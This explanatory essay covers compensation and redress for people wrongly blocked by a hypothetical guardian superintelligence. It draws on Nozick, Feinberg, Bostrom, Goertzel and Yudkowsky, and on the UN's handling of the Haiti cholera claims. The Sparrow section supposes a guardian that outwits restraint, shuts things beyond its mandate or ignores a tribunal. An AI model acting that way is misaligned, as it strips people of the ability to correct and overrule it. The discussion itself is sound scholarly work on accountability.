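# Remedies and compensation for people wrongly harmed by a guardian AI

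## What a guardian AI is and what its mistakes would cost people

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, whose only job would be to prevent catastrophic acts such as the release of an engineered plague. It would watch for such acts and could block an activity outright or impose a sanction, meaning a penalty or continuing restriction such as frozen assets, on people, companies and states. An operating body, presumably an organization that states set up by treaty, would run the system and answer for it.

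Any guardian AI would sometimes stop someone who would never have caused the predicted harm. Such a mistaken block raises the questions of what the victim is owed and who should pay. Writers on guardian-like systems have argued at length about whether to build one but have hardly addressed these questions. The useful evidence comes from institutions that already hold power over people who find it hard to sue them, such as the United Nations and the criminal courts, and from funds that compensate people injured by vaccines.

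### Three versions of the idea

The closest thing to a blueprint for a guardian AI is the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He worried that mass destruction was getting cheaper and required less and less skill, while governments stayed slow. He proposed a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge robot force. It would keep order while people worked out how to create still more powerful AI safely, and would hand control to a more intelligent system within 200 years. Its goals are broader than a guardian's, since they include helping to end disease and scarcity, but it must also act as a guardian by preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. The abstract of a later journal version, *Should Humanity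 Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, leaves open the possibility that the nanny would hold back runaway machine intelligence forever.

Goertzel's proposal includes no compensation for people the nanny wrongs. It requires the nanny to keep an open mind when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals, and gives it a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. Neither provision does much for one person with a grievance. Someone who says the nanny has the wrong facts about a particular building isn't saying that it misread its goals, and a majority might approve of closing a suspicious laboratory. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw after launch, when nobody could undo it.

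He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree because they think a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, an early guardian might make mistakes because its designers gave it a slightly wrong idea of harm, and better evidence would not correct that idea.

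Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a guardian that is far more powerful and much gentler with the people it stops. His Sysop (short for "system operator") is a superintelligence that runs the whole Solar System roughly as Windows runs a laptop, so that nobody can move a piece of matter except through it. He called it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." He expected one for two reasons. If each new superintelligence ruled its own territory, sooner or later one of them would attack and overrun everyone without perfect defences. And if defences were perfect, a ruling class could torture its subjects behind them and no outsider could intervene. The Sysop would prevent both and otherwise do what people asked of it. In Yudkowsky's example, a person could do anything with the matter they controlled until they tried to turn it into a laser aimed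 at someone's house, and then they would get an "illegal operation" error.

The Sysop passage has no provision for someone who gets that error undeservedly, perhaps because a refused command harms its victim much less than three months of closure. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. A guardian that has vanished cannot pay a claim, and neither can a nanny AI whose term has run out. Any duty to pay would have to fall on the body that operates the AI, and that body would need its own money.

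The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most careful argument for the job a guardian AI would do, though he did not propose giving it to a superintelligence. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that devastates civilization by default, and humanity has not drawn one so far. One example would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not fear punishment, that would be about 8,000 people. Deterrence would not stop them, so states would need preventive policing that could intercept practically every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

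In Bostrom's sketch of what this might look like, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. When software flags suspicious behaviour, a human officer watches the feed and can ask the wearer to explain, send an inspector or a drone, or ultimately order an arrest. At $140 per person per year, the scheme would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom does not recommend it all things considered, and he deliberately leaves most of its drawbacks aside. The wearer gets a chance to explain, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse, but these safeguards work before or during a mistake, not after it. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably back locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but he does not discuss what anyone would owe those innocent people.

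### One laboratory, three situations

Suppose a guardian AI mistakes a small vaccine laboratory for a weapons workshop and shuts it down for 90 days. The owner loses $300,000 in earnings and $100,000 worth of irreplaceable samples, and the guardian publicly names the owner as a suspect. The shutdown also injures an employee, who faces $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages, as well as pain. The measurable losses total $520,000, but what the two victims can fairly demand depends a great deal on how the shutdown came about.

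The guardian may have been careless or broken its own rules, for example by skipping a required check of the register of licensed laboratories before a closure. Or the operating body may have let the register go out of date, in which case the carelessness is human. Either way, somebody failed to do what they should have done, and the claim for redress is about as strong as such claims get.

The guardian may also have made a reasonable mistake, one that the evidence justified at the time. The laboratory had bought the equipment and microbes that a weapons maker would buy, and the guardian made every check, but the innocent explanation was true. Such mistakes need not be rare, even for a very intelligent guardian. Suppose that closing the laboratory would cost its owner $400,000 and the attack this might prevent would cost $1 billion. A guardian that weighs costs against risks would then close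 the laboratory at any probability of guilt above 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. Among laboratories right at that threshold, a guardian with perfectly accurate estimates would close 2,499 innocent ones for each weapons workshop it caught. Most of its targets would presumably look guiltier than that. Still, the worse the feared catastrophe, the lower the threshold, and greater intelligence does not change this arithmetic unless it also brings better evidence. Whether the owner deserves payment when nobody did anything wrong is a harder moral question, and the answer depends on who should bear the cost of a precaution that protects everybody.

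In the remaining situation, the guardian was right that the owner was building a weapon, but the employee, who knew nothing about it, was still hurt. The owner now has no claim. The employee has the same injury and bills as before, but there was no error to complain of, so any claim must rest on having been hurt to protect everyone else. Governments already accept similar reasoning when they pay for land they lawfully take for a road.

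Telling these situations apart could be very difficult. The guardian holds the evidence, and the operating body may have good reason to keep it secret, since explaining how the guardian spots weapons work would help the next weapons maker to hide. The best test of whether a block was necessary would be to see whether the attack happened without it, but a successful block makes that impossible. The laboratory is a fairly easy case because inspectors can open the freezers and find vaccine. Someone whom the guardian stopped over a plan or a purchase may have nothing to show an inspector. A scheme that paid only on proof of carelessness would turn many such people away for lack of evidence, whether or not the guardian had been careless.

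### What the victims could ask for

Redress means putting a wrong right, and money is only part of it. The UN's International Law Commission distinguishes three forms of reparation between states: restitution, compensation and satisfaction. The same distinctions are useful for individuals.

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong, as explained in a United Nations report on state responsibility. For the owner, that means lifting the block and returning whatever the guardian seized. Compensation is money for loss that restitution does not repair. No order can give back 90 days of trading or samples that no longer exist, so the owner also needs compensation.

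Satisfaction is acknowledgement of the wrong. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a state to give it for injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. It can be an admission of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. It may well matter more than money to someone whom a superintelligence has publicly called a suspected weapons maker, because customers and neighbours would not learn from a private payment that the accusation was false.

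A guarantee of non-repetition is a commitment, backed by an actual change, that the same wrong will not happen again. Such guarantees ought to be worth more from a guardian AI than from a police force. If a flaw in the AI's judgement leads it to mistake vaccine work for weapons work, every vaccine laboratory is at risk at once, and correcting that flaw protects them all.

| | Owner | Employee |
|---|---|---|
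| Restitution | Reopening, return of seized property, removal from any list of suspects | Return to the job |
| Compensation | $400,000 for earnings and samples, perhaps more for the damaged reputation | $120,000 for medical costs and lost wages, plus a sum for pain |
| Satisfaction | A public statement of innocence, as prominent as the accusation | An acknowledgement of the injury and an apology |
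| Guarantee of non-repetition | Correction of the flaw that caused the false alarm | A safer way of shutting down occupied buildings |

If the owner turns out to have been guilty, all of the owner's losses drop out of the table, but most of the employee's remain. Pain is hard to value because it has no market price. Somebody has to choose a figure, either by assessing the individual case or by using a tariff, a fixed list of sums for types of harm.

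A person with a good claim may be unable to enforce it. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, while immunity is protection from lawsuits or from the seizure of assets, and an organization can have both at once. Suppose a treaty makes the operating body immune in national courts. If the owner sues for $400,000, the judge dismisses the case without considering whether the closure was wrongful. The dismissal doesn't cancel any debt the body already had. The body could still waive its immunity, open its own claims office, or make an ex gratia payment, which is money given without admitting a legal duty. The owner might also look for someone to sue who has no immunity, such as a contractor or a member state.

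Conversely, a body with no immunity could go through a full trial and owe nothing, because the law requires fault and the court finds that the mistake was reasonable. Victims may therefore still get nothing even if campaigners succeed in having an immunity removed.

### Is redress enough?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to a guardian AI even if the operating body paid every claim in full and apologized. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) is about superintelligent AI in general. It begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about life under computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that we would still be pets even if the AI were kind, which is what most people who worry about this try to ensure.

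Sparrow's argument rests on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which freedom means more than the absence of interference. Pettit says one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A democratic government can pass coercive laws without dominating its citizens if its power is "hostage to reason," which requires two things. The government must justify itself in public to people who can contest what it does, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence fails the second requirement almost by definition, since the whole literature assumes that it could outwit any attempt to restrain it.

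A narrow mandate does not solve this problem for a guardian AI. The test concerns what the AI could do, even if its instructions may confine it to preventing catastrophes, and a machine able to shut any laboratory in the world could presumably also shut a newspaper. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence so that it never wants to exceed its role. He adds that locking in its motives would raise the risk that its fixed idea of human interests would diverge from those interests.

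Goertzel agreed with a blunter form of this complaint, that the whole scheme is odious, but answered that government is odious too and apparently necessary. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can remove governments and even a dictator needs soldiers willing to obey. An AI nanny with its own robots needs nobody's cooperation, as Goertzel concedes with his "Oops".

Redress that depends on the guardian's goodwill does not answer Sparrow's objection, just as paying the vet's bill does not stop a pet's owner from being its owner. A right to redress would supply much of the contestation that Pettit asks for if an independent tribunal could demand the guardian's reasons, hear the laboratory's side and give orders that the guardian has to follow. But neither this right nor any payment scheme could give people the power to stop a guardian that decided to ignore the tribunal. Redress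 therefore softens Sparrow's objection, and a strong enough version answers part of it. Answering the rest is as much an engineering problem as a legal one, because it depends on whether people can build a guardian that they can overrule.

Sparrow allows that people should perhaps accept such a master in some circumstances, and Bostrom's black ball is an obvious example. Anyone who accepts on those grounds has reason to care about the timing of redress as well as the amount. A tribunal that could reopen the laboratory on the fifth day would save most of the $300,000 in earnings and perhaps some of the samples, and it would give the owner a say while the guardian's decision was still in force. A cheque on the ninety-first day, however generous, would come too late to do either.

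## Nozick's protective agency and the duty to pay for reasonable mistakes

Even a fast tribunal would leave the laboratory's owner with some losses, and if the guardian made a reasonable mistake, the owner cannot blame anybody for them. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes one of the best-known arguments for paying in such a case, even though Nozick was a libertarian who held that a state may only protect people's rights. The book requires people who restrict others for their own safety to compensate them.

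### A firm that forbids risky acts

Nozick imagines people living without a government. Everyone may enforce their own rights, but most hire firms to do it for them, and in each territory one firm comes to dominate. A few independents still punish thieves themselves. Some use unreliable methods, such as consulting tea leaves, and might punish one of the firm's clients by mistake, so the firm forbids independents to punish its clients. An independent can then no longer credibly threaten a client who robs him, even if he would never have punished an innocent person. Nozick concludes that the clients owe him compensation. The cheapest way to provide it is to protect him too, at a reduced fee if necessary. The firm then protects everybody and has become a small state without violating anyone's rights.

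Nozick's argument was an answer to anarchists, who think that any state must violate rights. His protective agency is in much the same position as a guardian AI. It is the strongest power around, acts on its own judgement of who is dangerous, and sometimes stops harmless people.

The duty to pay rests on what Nozick calls the principle of compensation. His grounds for it are roughly these:

1. Some acts usually hurt nobody but carry a risk of serious harm. An epileptic who drives might have a seizure at the wheel, or might drive for a lifetime without an accident.
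2. People may sometimes forbid such acts instead of waiting to collect damages. The person who causes the harm might be unable to pay, and people fear some injuries even when they know that somebody will pay for them.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which of the people under the ban would have turned out harmless, and it seems unfair that the harmless ones should bear the whole cost of everybody's ignorance.
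4. If the forbidden activity is important and almost everyone else may do it, the ban puts the person at a disadvantage.
5. The added safety goes to those who imposed the ban, so they must make up the disadvantage.

Nozick does not derive the principle from anything more basic, and he admits he is somewhat uncomfortable leaving its details vague. Much of its appeal comes from the example of the epileptic, to whom the rest of us do seem to owe taxi fare.

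The principle also discourages excessive caution. If a ban costs the people it restrains more than it is worth to the people it protects, the protected people won't want to pay the compensation and so won't impose the ban. At the one-in-2,500 threshold worked out earlier for closing a laboratory, paying $400,000 to each of the 2,499 innocent owners would cost just under $1 billion, about as much as the one attack that the closures prevent. An operating body would therefore gain nothing by going below the threshold if it had to pay compensation, but might go far below it if it never had to pay.

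### Why less than full compensation

Nozick measures disadvantage against the normal situation of other people, not against how well off the person was before. If neighbours stop a manufacturer from using a dangerous process, he may lose money, but they owe him nothing as long as he has other profitable ways to run his business. They might owe him something if the process were his only possible livelihood. Someone stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers gets no compensation for the lost pleasure. The epileptic is owed only the extra cost of getting around without a car, because running a car would have cost money too. If taxis cost $6,000 a year and the car would have cost $4,000, the others owe $2,000.

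In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Toby Handfield distinguishes three measures of compensation. Market compensation is what the person would have obtained by bargaining beforehand. Full compensation is just enough to leave the person no worse off in their own eyes. The third measure, usually the smallest, covers the disadvantage but no other loss.

Nozick rules out market compensation with an argument about trade. When someone buys bread, the buyer and the baker each gain from the other's existence, so the baker can fairly bargain for a share of the gain. But when people pay a neighbour to give up a risky activity, they get only the safety they would have had if he had never existed, so he shouldn't profit from the payment.

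This argument still leaves room for full compensation. To justify paying less, Nozick appeals to two conflicting considerations. People may restrain someone dangerous, which suggests that they owe nothing, but the person they restrain might never have hurt anyone, which suggests that they owe full compensation. He thinks that paying for the disadvantage gives both considerations their proper weight, and denies that it is just a compromise. It's hard to see what else it is, since he gives no way of weighing them. This is the weakest step in the argument, and a large share of the compensation depends on it.

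### Objections to the principle

Nozick himself raises the most obvious objection. If people have a right to forbid the risky act, they need not pay, and if they have no such right, they should stop forbidding it. He replies that they may have a right to forbid it only if they pay. This reply shows only that such a conditional right is possible. Someone can still consistently hold that the public may restrain dangerous people without compensating them.

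A more practical difficulty is that almost any act is common under one description and rare under another. Few people run vaccine laboratories, for example, but running one is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does. Nozick noticed this, so he stopped asking what kind of act is banned and asked whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged. This only replaces one unclear question with another, because he says he has no theory of disadvantage.

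Handfield calls this a "rather serious shortcoming" and tries to work out what the theory would have to be. For an independent who loves hunting down the people who robbed him, the firm's protection is no substitute, yet Nozick thinks it is enough. So the measure of compensation must depend on what the lost activity is worth to people in general, not on one person's special attachment to it. On this reading, Handfield argues, even a strict believer in rights could accept a scheme in which drivers give up the right to sue each other for carelessness and receive payments that are often smaller but nearly certain. He concedes that he has no entirely satisfactory answer for someone who values the lost right in an unusual way. A body operating a guardian AI could defend a compensation tariff on similar grounds, and it would face the same complaint from anyone whose losses were unusual.

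The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard objected, in an essay in Mises Daily, that no existing state arose in anything like the way Nozick describes. A guardian AI that governments created by treaty wouldn't arise that way either, since most of the people under it would never have hired it. This objection challenges the guardian's authority, but it doesn't excuse the operating body from paying compensation, because a body with no right to restrict people presumably owes them at least as much as one that has the right.

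Nozick's view of preventive restraint poses the most serious difficulty for a guardian. Such restraint includes curfews and detention for people who have done no harm yet but seem likely to. If the feared harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made, he thinks the restraint is impermissible. It might be allowed for people who are unable to decide otherwise, but even then the public must compensate them, and compensation for detention would be enormously expensive. He imagines a guarded resort with hotels and recreational facilities, good enough that outsiders try to get in. He uses the example to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to recommend it, and he would immediately condemn any scheme that didn't provide adequate compensation.

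Taken strictly, Nozick's rule would stop a guardian from acting on predictions about what people will choose to do. People who worry about Bostrom's black balls will think this too strict, and they may be right, because a city could be destroyed while the guardian waits for a plotter's final decision. But the earlier the guardian steps in, the more people it will stop who would have changed their minds or who never had a plan at all. This burdens them more than Nozick was willing to allow, so relaxing his rule strengthens the case for compensating them.

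### A hiker, a ship and the rival view

Nozick's principle is about people who seem risky, but the duty to pay for justified harm looks even clearer when the victim posed no risk to anyone. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg (1977) described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would agree that the hiker is not to blame but should still pay for the damage.

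Feinberg explains this with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Judith Thomson. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's property right without violating it. The owner still had that right during the storm, so the hiker owes the owner compensation.

According to the rival view, a justified act wrongs nobody and so creates no debt. The cabin owner's right, fully spelled out, would include an exception for emergencies. The hiker stayed within that exception, so the owner has no claim against him. Feinberg replies that most people understand property differently. They would expect the hiker to express gratitude and regret, and they would think of the money as something owed, as with a loan, whereas any payment would be charity if the owner had no right in the situation.

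Feinberg may be wrong that a debt requires an infringed right. Someone could accept the emergency exception and still think the hiker should pay, simply because he saved his own life with another person's belongings. But that still supports Feinberg's conclusion that the hiker should pay. To reject it, a defender of the rival view has to say that the hiker owes nothing, which few people will accept.

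A real court faced almost the same question after a storm on Lake Superior. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when the wind rose to 50 miles an hour. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), found that the crew had shown good judgement and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It still made the shipping company pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and flung it against the dock, the company would have owed nothing. The judges added that if the crew had taken a valuable cable from the dock to tie up the ship, nobody would deny that the company owed its price.

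Judge Lewis dissented, and a colleague joined him. He argued that if the crew took due care, the damage was an inevitable accident, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk that a storm will trap one there. A defender of the guardian could make a similar argument about people who choose to work with dangerous microbes. It would have some force if their licences warned them about mistaken closures and they could pass the cost on to their customers. Without such a warning, it is hard to see how they accepted that risk.

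In the ship's case, the Supreme Court of Minnesota expressly set apart cases in which the plaintiff's own property was the danger. That distinction might help the guardian avoid payment, because it believed the laboratory it closed was the danger. But the belief was false, and the laboratory's owner was no more responsible for the threat than the dock's owner was for the storm.

The other, deeper difference is that the crew really did save the ship, whereas closing a vaccine laboratory saves nobody, because no attack was coming. If people owe compensation for justified harm only when they benefit from it, a mistaken closure creates no debt. The best answer is to consider the benefits of the policy as a whole. A guardian that closes every laboratory that looks like a weapons workshop will sometimes stop a real one, which makes everyone safer. Closing some innocent laboratories is part of providing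 that safety, just as damaging the dock was part of saving the ship. This also suggests that everyone the guardian protects should pay the compensation.

Governments and international bodies have not settled on either view. The Minnesota judges assumed that a state must pay for private property it takes out of public necessity. Some countries also compensate people they held in custody on reasonable suspicion who were later acquitted. The United Nations, however, denies liability for property that its peacekeepers damage out of "operational necessity."

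### Losses that money cannot repair

A duty to compensate is only useful if compensation is possible. In *Theories of compensation*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) distinguishes two kinds of compensation. The first gives people the means to pursue the same ends as before, as when money replaces a stolen car of a common model. The second gives people different satisfactions that are meant to be equally good, such as a holiday for someone who has lost a friend. This may leave them as well off as before, but in a different way, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the exchange.

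Goodin's best example is a survey for the Roskill Commission, which was studying where to put a third London airport. Interviewers asked residents what price would just make up for having to leave their homes and their area, and 8 percent said no price would. Goodin does not think these people were being silly. With £5 million they would no doubt have been better off in some sense, but the money could not have bought back their friends and neighbours.

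Goodin argues that only the first kind of compensation can make an otherwise wrongful policy legitimate. The second kind is better than nothing, and people should still get it when they have lost something irreplaceable, but planners may not count on it in advance to justify a policy. For example, he accepts paying £100,000 to a soldier's widow but objects to using that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

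A guardian AI would injure too many people if it took the sums in a compensation tariff as the true measure of the harm. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10 percent to 5 percent. By the usual calculation, she values the breast at $100,000. Yet she might sensibly insure herself only for the medical costs, because the insurance money would not restore what she had lost. People can want very much to avoid a loss and still have little use for money afterwards.

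Most of the owner's $300,000 in lost earnings is repairable, since money can replace money. Money is less adequate if the closure also made the owner lose a race to develop a vaccine. The $100,000 for the samples is a fair price for something the owner cannot buy again. If another laboratory has similar samples, having the operating body obtain some would be better than a cheque, because Goodin recommends the closest available substitute. For a ruined reputation, the closest substitute is a public declaration of innocence. The employee's wages and medical bills are repairable, and so is some of the injury if treatment works, but payment for pain belongs entirely to the second kind.

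Death is the extreme case, because the payment goes to somebody else. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to that payment while they are alive and enjoy the proceeds. The price could not exceed the payment multiplied by the chance that it comes due. For a $10 million payment and a one-in-a-million risk, that is $10, which would do little to compensate the person who dies.

Compensation also leaves out people whom the guardian harms only indirectly. Nozick points out that someone would probably fear having an arm broken even if guaranteed full compensation plus $500. Scientists may likewise fear a sudden closure and a public accusation, however generous the claims office is, and some may leave vaccine research as a result. Neither they nor the patients who go without the vaccines will be compensated.

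### What the laboratory's owner and a real attacker could claim

Under Nozick's usual measure, the owner might get very little for the lost earnings. A company with nine other laboratories is like the manufacturer who can fall back on other profitable work, while an owner who put everything into this one laboratory has a much better claim. In either case, the operating body should pay for the samples in full, because losing them is more like having the hiker burn your furniture than being banned from driving.

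A less famous passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* fits the laboratory better. A protective firm sometimes makes an independent wait while it finds out whether the client he wants to punish is guilty. If the independent's methods are unreliable, the firm owes him only for the disadvantage of the delay. But if the firm didn't know how reliable his methods were, and they turn out to be sound, it owes him full compensation. Similarly, the guardian stopped the laboratory's work without knowing what it was making, and inspectors then found vaccine. An epileptic is still a risky driver after being banned from driving, which is some reason to pay him less than his full loss. After the inspectors' finding, there is no such reason to pay the laboratory's owner less than $400,000.

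The smaller measure could still be useful for people who can't prove their innocence, such as someone the guardian stopped over a purchase or a plan. Nozick asks who should bear the burden of proof about reliability and leaves the question open. An operating body might pay these people for their disadvantage immediately and make up the difference if evidence later clears them. It would sometimes pay a guilty person, but innocent people would get at least partial compensation.

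If a flaw made the guardian close every vaccine laboratory at once, the claims might exceed what the operating body could pay. Nozick says that if a society is too poor to compensate the people it restrains, everyone else must give up enough to leave both groups about equally badly off. Laboratory owners would then get less than their full losses, but the people the guardian protects could not claim to be too poor to pay while remaining much better off than the owners.

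The owner may also have a claim to information. In Nozick's theory, everyone has a right to see enough information to judge whether the procedure used against them is reliable and fair, and may resist if nobody provides it. It would be hard for a guardian to meet this requirement while keeping its methods secret. Perhaps an independent body could examine the methods in private and publish the error rate, but a bare assurance that the procedure is sound would not meet Nozick's standard.

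If the owner really was building a weapon, the guardian owes the owner nothing for stopping the work. Feinberg makes the point with another of Thomson's examples, in which an aggressor ties a child to the front of a tank and drives it at someone who can survive only by blowing up the tank. The defender owes the aggressor nothing, but has a strong obligation to the child's parents. The employee who knew nothing about the weapon is in a position like the child's, and so has a claim for $120,000 and something for pain, even though the guardian was right about the laboratory.

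A guardian might also be right by luck. Suppose it skipped the required check of the register, closed the laboratory on a guess, and happened to find a weapon. Nozick is inclined to think that someone who punishes a guilty person by an unreliable method does not violate that person's rights but still acts wrongly, because he was in no position to know that the person was guilty. On this view the attacker still gets no compensation, but the operating body is accountable for using a method that could close a vaccine laboratory next time. Fining the body or making it correct the method would fit the wrong better than damages, because damages would go to a person who had tried to start a plague.

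## The UN and cholera in Haiti

United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010. The UN should have compensated the victims, but no court could make it do so. The case closely parallels a guardian AI's mistakes, because states created the UN by treaty to protect people and shielded it from national courts. The UN had rules for compensating bystanders but refused to apply them.

### How cholera reached Haiti

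New peacekeepers from Nepal began moving into a UN camp at Mirebalais on 8 October 2010. They had finished their training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak there. Within days, a few villagers who drew water from a stream near the camp's toilets fell ill. On 16 or 17 October a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks. The septic pit was full, but the driver dumped the load anyway, and much of it ran into the stream and then the Artibonite River. By the next morning many people downstream had caught cholera.

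This account comes from *Extreme poverty and human rights* by Philip Alston (2016), who was a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the UN on a particular subject. He attacks most of what the UN did next. By late May 2016 the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, and the true number of deaths was probably much higher.

Some scientists at first suspected that the microbe already lived in Haitian waters and that an earthquake in January 2010 had stirred it up. The UN Secretary-General appointed four independent experts, who rejected this theory in May 2011. They found overwhelming evidence that human activity had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain. They also thought the outbreak could not have happened without Haiti's poor sanitation and health care. They therefore blamed a "confluence of circumstances" and concluded that no group or individual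 was at fault. Two years later, they wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source.

UN officials relied for years on the experts' finding of no fault. As Alston points out, the experts named no legal standard and later explained only that they did not "feel" anyone had introduced cholera deliberately. But the victims were complaining of carelessness. An operating body could make the same mistake if the laboratory's owner complained that the guardian had never checked the register and the body replied that the guardian had acted in good faith.

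### A claim that nobody would hear

On 3 November 2011, lawyers filed a claim with the UN mission on behalf of about 5,000 victims. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, measures to prevent more infections, and a public apology.

What happened next depended on the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946). Section 2 gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case, and even then nobody may seize its assets. Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private law character. Private law covers wrongs and agreements between private parties, such as an injury from careless driving or a broken lease. Together, the two sections seem to offer victims another way to have their claims heard in exchange for giup access to the courts.

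The UN answered in February 2013, more than 15 months after the lawyers filed the claim. It called the claims "not receivable" under section 29 because considering them would require "a review of political and policy matters." The lawyer Kristen Boon noted in Opinio Juris' *UN Flatly Rejects Haiti Cholera Claim* that the two-page letter did not explain why this took the dispute outside private law. The claimants were private people who wanted money for an injury caused by carelessness. They asked for a mediator or at least a meeting. In July the UN's chief lawyer refused both, saying the claims were not receivable, and the claimants had no way to appeal.

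In October 2013, victims sued the UN in New York. It never appeared in court, but the United States government argued on its behalf that the UN was immune, and a judge dismissed the case in January 2015. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal after considering three arguments.

The victims mainly argued that the UN has immunity only if it offers the hearing that section 29 requires. The judges replied that section 2 mentions one exception, an express waiver, which implies there are no others. Treaties that make one promise depend on another normally use words such as "if" or "provided that," but no such words connect these two sections. The UN had once told the World Court that UN immunity leaves no plaintiff without a remedy. The judges thought this showed at most that section 29 was a real obligation.

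The victims also argued that the UN had broken the treaty and so lost the immunity it gave. The judges refused to consider this, because private people cannot complain about a breach of a treaty between states unless a state objects, and none had. Finally, the American plaintiffs claimed a constitutional right to be heard in federal court. The judges answered that such a right would also abolish the immunity of judges, prosecutors and legislators.

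The court's reading of section 2 is hard to fault. But the judges never decided whether the UN had broken section 29, and the victims had no other body they could ask. Under the Convention, a member state that disputes the UN's reading can have the question referred to the World Court, whose opinion both sides must accept. No government did this for the cholera victims, and Alston criticized Haiti's governments for being reluctant to press the matter.

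The drafters of a treaty for a guardian AI could avoid this result by granting the operating body immunity "provided that" it gives every claimant an independent hearing. If no hearing was available, a judge in the laboratory's country could then take the case. Courts elsewhere have sometimes required a reasonable alternative to a lawsuit even without such wording, but victims should not have to depend on that. The treaty should also let individuals start a case themselves, since their government may be reluctant to challenge the body that protects it from plagues.

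### Was it a question of policy?

Alston makes four replies to the UN's view that the claims were about policy:

1. The claims had every feature of an ordinary negligence suit. The victims said that the UN had failed to screen its troops for cholera, build adequate toilets, test the water and act quickly once people fell ill. The UN often handles negligence claims, especially after traffic accidents.
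2. A company or a landowner has the same duty to dispose of its waste safely.
3. Almost any claim might require someone to look at the UN's internal policies. If that were enough to reject a claim, nobody could ever get damages from the UN. The Secretary-General had described political claims in 1995 as grievances usually about decisions of the Security Council or the General Assembly, often in the form of "rambling statements."
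4. The UN had rejected claims over the massacres in Rwanda and Srebrenica, but those accused peacekeepers of failing in their main task, which involves military judgement. Avoiding the spread of cholera does not.

The hardest precedent for Alston is Kosovo, where the UN refused claims from people who got lead poisoning in camps the UN had set up. He suggests that Kosovo differs from Haiti because the UN was acting as a temporary government there and the contamination predated its mission. This distinction is weak, since the UN had still put people in the camps. But the UN's own human rights panel found the Kosovo mission responsible in 2016, so the case does little to justify the refusal in Haiti.

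The UN has a reasonable argument about part of the claim, because screening troops for disease involves medical judgements with drawbacks either way. According to the United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016), the UN's experts suggested giving antibiotics to personnel from countries with cholera, but a group of international health specialists advised against this on scientific and medical grounds. A claims tribunal might be badly placed to settle such a dispute, but it could easily decide whether a camp should have a septic pit with enough capacity. The UN could have heard the complaint about sewage while declining to review its medical policy.

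An operating body could abuse the policy argument even more easily, because everything a guardian does follows from some general rule. The probability threshold for closing a laboratory is a policy about acceptable risk, and a tribunal might reasonably leave it to the states that run the guardian. But whether the guardian followed its rules and whether the building contained vaccine are questions of fact about one case. A treaty should say that a claimant can always have those questions answered.

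### How the UN normally pays

The UN has accepted liability since its earliest peacekeeping operations for damage its forces do on duty. According to a report by the United Nations (1996), a local claims review board usually examines a claim and offers a sum. The board consists of at least three UN officials, typically including the mission's chief administrator and its finance chief. Most claimants accept the offer and sign a release. Claims above the board's financial limit go to headquarters.

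The UN's standard agreement with host countries promises a more independent body, a standing claims commission. The UN and the host government would each choose one member, and they would choose the chair together. In a follow-up report, the United Nations (1997) admitted that no mission had ever set up such a commission. It recommended keeping the commission as an option, because people might see the UN as "a judge in its own case" when its own officials sat on the boards. According to Boon, there had still been no commission by 2013.

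General Assembly resolution 52/247, *Third-party liability* (United Nations, 1998), limited what the UN would pay. Victims must claim within six months of suffering or discovering the harm, and no later than a year after the mission's mandate ends, though the Secretary-General can accept late claims in exceptional circumstances. For injury, illness or death, the UN pays for economic losses at local rates, up to $50,000 per person, and nothing for pain.

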